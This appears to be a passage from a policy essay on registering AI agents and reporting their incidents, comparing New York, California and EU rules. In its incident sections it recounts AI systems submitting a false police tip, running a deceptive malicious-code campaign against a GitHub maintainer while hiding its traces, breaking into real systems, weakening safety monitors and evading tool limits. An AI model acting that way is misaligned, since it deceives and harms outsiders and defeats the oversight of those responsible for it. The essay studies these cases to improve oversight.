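New York divides the cost of running the scheme among the large developers. This funding looks more secure than Washington's funding for guardianship monitoring, which depends on what legislators choose to spend. The office may still struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, because the developers want to hire them too.

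A White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". This is a weak objection to a form for names and addresses, which a company with $500 million in revenue could fill in for all fifty states. The objection would be stronger if every state registered model versions and defined a new version differently, so it would matter more for states to agree on that definition than to use the same form.

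### A sample entry for an agent

An entry for the wholesaler's purchasing agent could list owners and contacts, as New York's statement does, and add what an inspector needs to know about the agent itself. The company and details below are invented.

| Field | Sample entry | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number and status | AG-10482, active until 30 June 2027 | Everyone |
| Steward | Northfield Wholesale, Inc., Albany, New York | Everyone |
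| Signing officer | Dana Ruiz, chief operating officer | Name: everyone. Contact details: government |
| Owners of the steward | Two people with 50% each | Government |
| Purpose | Buys packaging and cleaning supplies | Everyone |
| Limits | $20,000 a day for all copies together; at most 1,000 copies at once | Government; suppliers may ask for the spending limit |
| Models | Registration numbers of the purchasing model and the invoice-reading model, with versions | Everyone |
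| Accounts and systems | One bank account, one cloud account, the company's stock database | Government |
| Location of logs | Name of the storage company and how long it keeps them | Government |
| Successor steward | Hudson Trustees LLC, which has agreed in writing | Government |
| Complaints | An email address and telephone number that a person answers | Everyone |
| History | Date and reason for every change to the entry | Dates: everyone. Reasons: government |

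The limits apply to all copies together because of the $500,000 problem. Listing the bank and cloud accounts lets an inspector go straight to the bank and the cloud provider. The history matters, and earlier versions of the entry should stay on file, because a steward could otherwise raise the spending limit after an excessive purchase and appear never to have broken it.

Some fields would change often. If the developer updated the purchasing model every two weeks, a steward who had to amend the entry by hand would soon fall behind. The developer could notify the register of each new version once, and the register could update every linked agent's entry automatically. The steward would then have to report only changes it made itself, such as giving the agent a second bank account.

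### When a steward sells, dissolves or dies

An AI is most likely to lose its steward during a handover, so a statute would have to keep somebody responsible throughout. When the wholesaler sells its agent, it should remain the steward until the buyer's registration takes effect, just as a guardian's resignation counts only once the court approves it. Both companies would sign the transfer. The seller would file a closing report covering everything up to the handover, then give the buyer the logs and keep a copy in case the two later disagree about who caused a problem.

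A change in who owns the steward needs a simpler rule, because the steward itself stays the same. Under the A-corp proposal, each company would disclose the people who ultimately own it and publicly record any change, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

New York's law requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, but the duty to file it falls on large frontier developers, and the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model or started to. A company that bought a finished model and had never trained one would seem to fall outside that definition. A sale could then remove a model from the state's records when officials most need to know who has it. Placing the duty on whoever owns the model would close this gap.

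A company might also dissolve and leave its agent running on prepaid servers. To prevent this, the state office that registers companies could refuse to complete a dissolution until the company transferred or shut down every AI in its name. In a bankruptcy, the court-appointed trustee could act as temporary steward, since the trustee already controls the company's accounts. The officer who last signed for the company would still owe the final report after the company closed.

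If an individual steward dies, the successor named in the register would take over once they accept the role. Until then, the agent could make payments already due but not start anything new. The successor should have agreed in advance, because few people would want to inherit liability for a relative's trading software without warning. If nobody accepted within, say, thirty days, the government could appoint a temporary steward or order the agent's hosts to shut it down. The deposit or insurance that Leibo and colleagues propose for damages could also pay the temporary steward.

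### Who signs, and what a signature does

A register can name a company as steward, but a person has to answer for what the company files. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that for two thousand years the law has governed nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, through human officeholders it can "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". AI agents reverse this arrangement, because they can act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible.

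The three contacts on New York's form only partly fill that role. The act makes them responsible for receiving inquiries but does not require an officer to vouch for the form's contents. If the information is false, the developer faces the penalty. DIGIT controls the form, so it could probably add a signed statement.

American law requires much more of the people who sign company accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify every annual and quarterly report personally. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that bring important information to them, and must tell the auditors about serious weaknesses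 and certain frauds. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison.

The duty to certify controls is the part most worth copying. An officer who avoids learning about problems can truthfully sign that a report is accurate "to my knowledge". Ignorance is harder to use as an excuse if the officer has also certified that the company has a working system for finding problems. Someone signing for an AI agent would certify that the report lists every reportable incident they know of, that the company logs what every copy of the agent does, and that they have told the auditor about any period when the logging failed. The signer should also have the power to stop the agent. A junior compliance officer who can neither see the logs nor switch anything off could do little to check the report or act on it.

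California and New York instead ban false statements by the company. The two states' laws are very similar, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports they require as identical. Both laws ban a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its safety framework. Both laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

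A statement must be both reasonable and made in good faith to qualify for the exception. Suppose a developer writes that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and a university team later shows that it can. If the developer had tested the model carefully and believed the results, the statement would probably qualify. If the developer sincerely believed the claim but had hardly tested the model, it would have acted in good faith but not reasonably. The exception makes sense for judgements like this because testing is uncertain, and developers who risked a penalty for every honest mistake would write as little as they could.

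The same leniency is less suitable for plain facts. A wholesaler can count how many payments its agent made, and an error in the count should at least create a duty to correct it. New York's law is inconsistent on this. If a disclosure statement contains false information, the daily penalty runs until the developer corrects the information. But a developer that learns more about a safety incident after reporting it "may" file an amended report, and the act's reporting section does not require it to. A stewardship law could keep the good-faith exception for judgements and require stewards to correct factual errors within a few days of discovering them.

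### Who may read the reports

Under New York's act, DIGIT publishes the names of registered developers but not their contact details. Developers publish their own safety frameworks and transparency reports, and may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 allows redactions on the same terms.

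The developer initially decides what to redact, and neither law requires it to send the government the unredacted version automatically. Unless officials ask for the full text, they may see only the redacted version that the public sees. DIGIT may consider a rule requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks.

Incident reports are even more secret. New York exempts them from its public records law and lets only authorised staff see the summaries of risks from internal use. The act also exempts the internal-use assessments, although the exemption cites section 1421 and the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat the mismatch as a drafting error. From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. If only a few companies report anything, those totals may have to be very vague to keep anyone from being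 identified.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer's account of how it trained a model could save a competitor months of work. A detailed description of how a model deceived its developer's monitoring could help someone else defeat a similar system, and might end up in the training data of later models. Companies may also write more candidly for a regulator than for the public. Hadfield accepts confidentiality for the model registry and compares it to tax, where officials see commercial details that the public does not. On this view, the registry exists to inform the government, and lawmakers can pursue public transparency separately.

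Outsiders cannot correct errors in a report they cannot see. Suppose a frontier model escapes its operator's control in a hospital and injures a patient, and the developer falsely reports that the hospital had switched off a safeguard. The hospital never reads the report, so it has no way of knowing that there is a false claim to rebut. DIGIT must also set up a way for members of the public to report incidents, which could bring in the hospital's version. However, the office only "may" review reports from the public, while it must review those from developers.

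Guardianship courts partly solve this problem by sending the report to people who know the ward and letting them object. A government could show the relevant part of an incident report to the people it concerns, on condition that they keep it confidential. It could also publish an index listing only the date and general type of each incident. A hospital that could not find its own incident in the index would know that something was wrong. If a report described a security flaw that the developer had not yet fixed, the government could delay the entry until the repair. A dated index might let people guess which company was involved, but that seems a modest drawback when the alternative is that nobody outside the office can spot an omission.

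Other governments are also outsiders, and some have their own reporting laws. Illinois and California do, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer might report an incident to one state and not another, either because the definitions differ or because it hopes nobody will compare the reports. New York's act already lets DIGIT share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. Narayan proposes using an existing financial regulation platform as a secure channel between states, which would not require a new law.

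That would be quicker than building a new system, and DIGIT already belongs to a financial regulator. Keeping the shared copy confidential would be harder, because New York can exempt a report from its own public records law but not from another state's. Unless an agreement or a federal statute protected reports on the platform, the receiving state's law would normally determine whether a journalist there could obtain them. Developers would then have reason to worry about the state with the weakest protection, so participating states would need to agree on confidentiality terms before exchanging any reports.

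## Reporting what the AI does

Once a steward is on the register, the government needs to know what the steward's AI has been doing. It makes sense for the steward to keep a full log, which an inspector can ask to see, and to send only a short summary every few months, because an agent that buys supplies all day produces more text than any office could read. When something goes badly wrong, the steward also files an urgent incident report.

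### The log that stays with the steward

A log is a time-ordered record of what an AI system received, produced and did. When the wholesaler's purchasing agent pays for something, the log should show the instruction behind the payment, who gave it, and which tools and permissions the agent had at the time. It should also include the exact message the agent sent to the supplier's system, the reply, the number of the copy that acted, and the model version it ran on. If a spending limit, an error or an employee stopped the payment, the log should show that too, because a failed attempt can reveal as much about the agent as a successful one.

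A log is least informative about who was affected. The agent records a web address or an account number, and a person usually has to work out whose it is and whether the owner minded. The steward would have to add that information later in a separate note, leaving the original entry unchanged.

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models shows why a steward should keep the whole log, not just the parts that look interesting. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while gathering material for the evaluation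 group METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The fourth case came to light about seven months after it happened. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, so a steward who deleted a January log as soon as that period ended would have had nothing to search in August. Two years would be a safer minimum. But keeping logs longer also exposes more personal data to theft, because an agent's logs are full of other people's names, addresses and bank details.

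An inspector might also want a different company's model to repeat part of the search, because Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models and a model may overlook behaviour that it would class as normal. Inspectors can trust even a complete log only as far as sealing and outside storage protect it from editing.

### The periodic summary

A government will learn about an agent's ordinary behaviour mostly from summaries. New York's quarterly summaries cover only the risks of internal use, so a developer need not include how many payments its agents made or how often they ignored an instruction.

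Companies already publish some of this information. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic issues a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, and has begun to add separate reports on model behaviour. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) notes that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour. These documents are often candid, but each company chooses which behaviour to describe and how to group it, so readers cannot easily compare behaviour across companies or quarters.

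A steward's summary should therefore consist mainly of counts the government has defined in advance. The wholesaler might report that its agent made 46,000 payments totalling $1.3 million in the quarter and never spent more than $19,200 in a day. It would add that the spending limit blocked 212 payments, that employees cancelled nine, that the agent gained access to one new supplier's ordering system, and that logging failed for four hours on 11 May. It would also list the reference number of every incident report it had filed.

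The number of blocked payments may be the most useful figure. If the limit stopped 12 payments last quarter and 212 this quarter, something about the agent has changed, even though no improper payment went through. An inspector could then ask for the log of those 212 payments.

A steward with nothing to report should still file and say so, since silence could also mean that the steward has disappeared.

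### The incident report

The purpose of an incident report is to let someone act quickly. California asks only for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. That is enough to alert an official but might not be enough for the official to decide whom to call.

For an agent, the report should also include the instruction it was given, its tools and permissions, its actions on outside systems, the people affected and whatever stopped it. The instruction helps show whether the incident was misuse or malfunction. If a manager told the purchasing agent to overpay a friend's company, the police need to talk to the manager. If the manager asked for the cheapest boxes and the agent overpaid anyway, other businesses using the same model may have the same problem. What stopped the agent matters because an incident that a safeguard caught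 is less alarming than one that ended by luck.

Nobody can establish all of this in three days. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, the company sends an initial report, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. New York makes amending a report optional, so mistakes in an early report might never be corrected.

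### What the existing laws count as an incident

The frontier laws differ more in their deadlines than in what they count as serious. IRMI, an insurance industry publisher, sets out New York's definitions, which closely follow California's.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025 |
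| What counts | Death or injury from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights; death or injury from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four events | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
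| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it | Under the code, when the company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

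Under both American laws, the developer has only 24 hours to report if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. In New York, the developer sends the 24-hour report to an appropriate law enforcement or public safety agency and must still report separately to DIGIT within 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

The deception clause is the only one in the American laws that does not require harm to have happened, but it is narrow. It covers only a model's deception of its own developer, not of a customer or a stranger, and it excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to provoke it.

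The EU's definition is broader because it includes damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The four break-ins that Anthropic found might be reportable under the code, but they would be reportable in New York only if somebody had been hurt or the damage had been catastrophic.

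### When the clock starts

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, not when the incident happens. The second trigger prevents a company from delaying its report by putting off the determination.

It is less clear what it means for a company to know something. Suppose a program scans an agent's logs on Monday and flags a transcript. An employee reads it on Thursday, and the lawyers conclude the following Tuesday that it describes a reportable incident. The reporting period has certainly begun by that Tuesday, and it probably began on Thursday. It began on Monday only if a software flag counts as the developer "learning" something, which the definition does not settle. The question will come up often if companies use AI to read millions of transcripts. A stewardship law could treat a flag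 as knowledge after, say, three working days, whether or not anyone has read it. That would discourage stewards from letting flags pile up, but it would also tempt some to make their scanners less sensitive.

A deadline of this kind does not help with an incident that nobody has looked for, so the law would need a separate duty to search, for example by scanning each week's logs for actions on outside systems. Every incident report should also give the dates when the incident happened, when the steward found it and when the steward reported it. An official could then see whether the steward was slow to find the incident or to report it.

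### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident in July 2026 illustrates the difference. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the tip form, falsely writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

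Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after the incident had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and did not explain why it was marked that way. It had never reached homicide investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The three kinds of record would have described the tip in different detail.

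| | Log | Quarterly summary | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The full text given to the model | "Invents and performs tasks on random web pages" | Never log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive; nothing about forms in general |
| Tools and permissions | Every tool available in that session | Access to live websites | Could submit forms on live websites |
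| Action on outside systems | Web address, time and every word typed | One of the total number of forms submitted | A false tip about a murder, quoted in full |
| Who was affected | Only the web address | Number of public bodies contacted | Philadelphia police; possibly the victim's family and anyone who fitted the description |
| What stopped it | No sign that anything did | Number of submissions that no safeguard caught | The tip was in the site's spam; Anthropic's instructions had not prevented it |

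No frontier law required Anthropic to report any of this. New York's act was not yet in effect, and it would not have required a report anyway, because nobody died or was injured, one false tip falls far short of a catastrophic risk, and the model deceived the police rather than its developer. California's law was in effect but has the same gaps. The tip also falls outside the EU's definition of a reportable incident, since it did no serious harm to health, property or infrastructure, and the EU rules on fundamental rights do not cover an American police form.

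It is also unclear whether the American laws cover the model. Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, and an outsider cannot tell whether version 4.5 exceeds the computing threshold, even if any later fine-tuning is counted, as it is under New York's act. A small model can send a false tip as easily as a large one, so a stewardship law that covered agents based on what they do would avoid the question.

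If the tip had been reportable, New York's 72 hours, counted from 28 September, would have run out on 1 October, six days before Anthropic contacted the police. California's 15 days would have lasted until 13 October. Neither deadline would have applied to the much longer period before the discovery. In either state, Anthropic would have had to report to a government office but not to the Philadelphia police, who were best able to find the tip and discard it. A stewardship law should require the steward to notify whoever the AI affected as well as the government.

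The incident was worth reporting because it exposed a mistake that other companies could easily make. The instructions listed forbidden actions, and submitting a form was not on the list. Another steward could fix the same gap in five minutes if someone told them about it. The tip itself landed in a spam folder, and Anthropic describes the cases in its October report as having "minimal real-world impact", which seems fair. Anthropic still published the case, notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House, though no law required it to. A less forthcoming company could have kept quiet without breaking any of the frontier laws.

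### An attack during a British government test

A more serious incident happened the same month, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes it in unusual detail. The institute was comparing two "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking challenge. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

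Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone questioned it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files containing malicious code and left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

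On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, the institute had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It then searched all 122 runs and, in 10 of them, found a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

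This is close to what a good incident report should look like. The institute describes the task and says that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. It admits that nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off outside systems. It also explains that the damage was limited because a human maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that its monitoring caught the traffic only after the fact, and that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

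On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way. The two agree on the main events but count them differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers only Mythos 5 and reports nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI's count covers all seven models and comes to 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. Both figures are correct, so a company could choose whichever made it look better. The government's reporting form would have to specify the unit, and counting each model's runs separately would be the most informative.

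Anthropic writes that the actions "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, writes that "no real-world harm was caused". Both statements can be true. A maintainer who argues with invented colleagues loses some time and perhaps some trust in strangers, but suffers nothing that a statute would call harm, so a reporting rule that depends on harm would not cover that case.

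In August AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. Its October work makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to a misunderstanding. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said when asked separately that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

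### Who should report when a tester runs the system

None of the frontier laws clearly required a report of this incident either. Nobody was injured, and the agent deceived a stranger rather than Anthropic. New York's act defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, so a government institute such as AISI cannot be a frontier developer under it, and AISI had not trained the model anyway. Lending a model to an outside body mainly for evaluation also does not count as deploying it.

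AISI was in the best position to report first because it held the logs, its staff saw the warning, and it could shut the agent down. Anthropic was better placed to find out whether Mythos 5 had done anything similar elsewhere, and to change the model. A sensible rule would require whoever runs the system to file the incident report and send the relevant log to the developer. The developer would then have perhaps 30 days to report whether it had found the same behaviour in other uses. Both reports would carry the same reference number so the government would not count one incident twice.

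This division also makes it harder for either side to give a self-serving account. A tester whose prompt was faulty has some reason to blame the model, and a developer has some reason to blame the prompt, so having both accounts is more useful than having one. AISI also planned an outside review by METR.

The rule must cover cases where the roles are mixed. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, a partner company had built the tests. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic, the developer, held the evidence, and the partner knew the test environment. In such cases, whoever holds the logs should have to report, and the partner should have to answer questions about the set-up.

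Some testers may worry that a duty to report will make them reluctant to test dangerous behaviour. That would be a loss, because tests like AISI's are meant to find such behaviour before customers do. The duty should therefore cover only what an agent does to outsiders. If Mythos 5 had attacked only the simulated network, it would have been doing the task, and the result would belong in a report on the model's capabilities.

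### Where to set the threshold

A government that asks for too many incident reports will not read them. If any sign of contact with the internet had triggered a report, Anthropic's wide search would have produced 9.2 million reports, of which four described break-ins. An office with one full-time employee, as DIGIT had in September, would not have found those four.

The failures of a high threshold are harder to notice, because the incidents it excludes don't appear in the state's files. If New York's definition had been in effect during the summer of 2026, it would probably have produced no reports about the false tip, the attack on the open-source project or the four break-ins. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closer to meeting the definition, because the agents got round the company's restrictions. But OpenAI could have argued that the agents had not used "deceptive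 techniques" against it or materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, lists "how to triage information about AI incidents" among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Its examples of risks that have become real are models that exploited unknown software flaws and models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Neither involves a death or an injury, so California's definition could miss the developments that worry the people advising on how to implement it.

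Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same on that approach. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Under a New York-style definition, United would not have had to report its near miss, because nobody was hurt.

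The United States collects aviation reports in two ways. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of certain listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, whether or not anyone is injured. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can voluntarily report lesser events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with money from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At least two expert analysts read each report. They look first for hazards that need an immediate alert, then classify the report and try to work out the cause. NASA removes names before it adds a report to the public database.

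Pilots have a good reason to take part, because the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation that they report within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also helps that the reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anybody.

Two of these ideas would suit AI agents. The first is a list of reportable events, which is easier to apply than a rule that requires forecasting catastrophe, and which includes incidents that ended harmlessly. The second is a separate channel for near misses, which would let engineers and testers describe small failures without exposing their employer to a penalty each time. This protection would need tighter limits for companies than for pilots, since a firm with a thousand agents could otherwise routinely report every breach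 and avoid every penalty. Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report.

A steward's urgent list could include entering an outside system without permission, deceiving a person or a public body outside the organisation, continuing after an order to stop, and causing an injury or a large financial loss. The open-source attack and the break-ins would clearly belong on it. The false tip would too, though a one-page report would be enough. Attempts that a safeguard blocked would go into the quarterly summary, and everything else would stay in the log.

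Some behaviour is trivial in a single case but worrying when it happens often. For example, Anthropic described in October how Claude had used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A steward who saw this once could reasonably leave it for the summary. If it appeared in 3,000 sessions in a week, it would suggest that the model had acquired a habit of evading restrictions. The steward should then file one urgent report covering all 3,000 sessions, with the date of the earliest case.

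## Reporting how the AI is built, changed and used in-house

An agent may start to misbehave because of something its developer did weeks earlier, such as training the model further or giving it a new tool. A government that receives only incident reports learns of that change late, if at all. It learns even less about models that a company keeps for its own staff, since they have no customers to complain. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies could use their most advanced systems in-house for long periods, with wide permissions, without regulators knowing. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their testing environments, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

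### Events that call for a notice

A steward could report the main steps in an AI's development with six short notices.

| Event | What the notice would give | Why the government would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Planned amount of compute, purpose, and who can stop the run | Officials can ask about safeguards before the model exists |
| End of the run | Compute actually used; any pauses and the reasons for them | The company now has a model that staff can use and thieves can steal |
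| Further training | What the company wanted to change, and which agents use the new version | An agent can behave differently under the same name |
| New tools or permissions | What the AI can now reach or alter | The AI can do more although nobody has retrained it |
| Wider internal use | Which teams have access, since when, and for what work | A fault can affect more of the company without any public release |
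| Use of the AI to build its successor | Which parts of the work it does, and who checks them | A flaw in one model could pass into the next |

The wholesaler from the earlier examples doesn't train any models, so it would mostly report new tools and permissions. The developer of the model it rents would report the training.

Permissions are easy to overlook because changing them takes a minute and doesn't change the model. In October OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An official who knew that coding agents could edit such safeguards would have known to ask who reviewed the edits.

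A duty to report further training needs a threshold, because developers adjust their models constantly. SB 53 counts the compute for later fine-tuning along with the original run when determining whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations. A stewardship law could likewise require a notice each time the running total of further training grows by, say, 5% of the original compute. A company could not then avoid the notice by splitting one run into ten. But a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards, so any training meant to change them should require a notice, whatever its size.

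### What the existing rules require

In California, the main public document is the developer's safety framework. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects and to follow it. The subjects include how the developer decides whether a model has potentially catastrophic capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft, reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and manages the risk that such a model will evade oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

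If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The statute does not require it to publish before acting on the change. On 1 June, a developer could raise the capability level that triggers extra safeguards. It could then give its staff a model that the old framework would have restricted on 2 June, and tell the public at the end of the month.

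SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Most developers must list only a few items, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers don't have to report when training began, how much compute it took or which other models helped. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report for a model it keeps in-house.

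For such a model, the state relies mainly on the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. A summary is due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The act does not define "reasonable", so a developer could propose six months, and the office would have to object if it wanted summaries more often. The act also does not specify what a summary must contain, or what a developer must submit for a quarter in which it assessed nothing. California keeps these summaries from the public, as New York does.

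The European Union asks for more information, and earlier. Under the AI Act, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will, which can happen while the model is still in training. The code of practice also calls for signatories to give the AI Office a model report by the time they put the model on the market. The report describes how the company built the model, how it expects the model to behave and what its tests found. It must also explain why the company considers the remaining systemic risk acceptable and what circumstances would undermine that judgement.

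A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. If the cause is a change the company plans to release, it must update the report before the release. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code has the same weakness as California's law, in that the model report depends on a model reaching the market, so a company that used a model purely for its own research might not owe one.

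| Document | When it is due | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | Everyone, with redactions |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | On release | Everyone, with redactions |
| Internal-use summary (SB 53) | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Selected state officials |
| Notice of passing the compute threshold (EU AI Act) | Within two weeks | European Commission |
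| Model report (EU code) | On release, with later updates | AI Office; the public gets a summary where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

### Filing by the calendar and filing by event

How often a steward should file reports depends on how fast AI is changing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one kind of change that matters for AI development, how efficiently models choose experiments. They gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two human experts also attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

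The score, or multiplier, is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

If that pace held, the multiplier would double four times in a year, to 16 times its starting value. Just before each new report arrived, a government relying on yearly reports would have a figure one-sixteenth of the true value. The figure would be a quarter of the true value with the EU code's six-monthly updates, and half with quarterly reports.

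These numbers are rough. The trend covers less than a year of releases, and the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months. The change between yearly reports would be fivefold at the slow end and more than a hundredfold at the fast end. The choice of measure matters even more. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, performance doubled every 14.6 months, so it would less than double between yearly reports. The tasks are also smaller and easier to score than real frontier research.

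Still, a government would be least likely to notice the faster measure on its own. By Jaffe and Sherburn's definition, doubling the multiplier has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for experiments, but an office that only counted a company's chips would see no change.

The smooth curve also doesn't show that a company's AI improves in jumps, each time the company finishes a new model. If the company files its quarterly report on 31 March and gives its researchers a much stronger model on 1 April, the report will be out of date for three months. If the company also had to report such events within five days, the government would know about the new model by 6 April.

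Filing by event has the opposite weakness, because when a company files nothing, an official cannot tell whether nothing happened or something went unreported. Some changes also have no obvious date. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, describes growth that comes a little every day. A company whose internal use grows this way could truthfully say that no event had occurred. The rule could instead require a notice each time internal use doubles, which at that pace would mean about one a month.

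It seems best to use both event notices and quarterly summaries. The steward would send a notice within a few days of each listed event, and its quarterly summary would list all the notices or confirm that there were none. The summary alone would be enough for a wholesaler that rarely changes anything.

### What OpenAI has chosen to disclose

Two OpenAI publications show what reports on internal use might contain. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and a second report with the same main title on 18 November. Both deal with progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of later AI.

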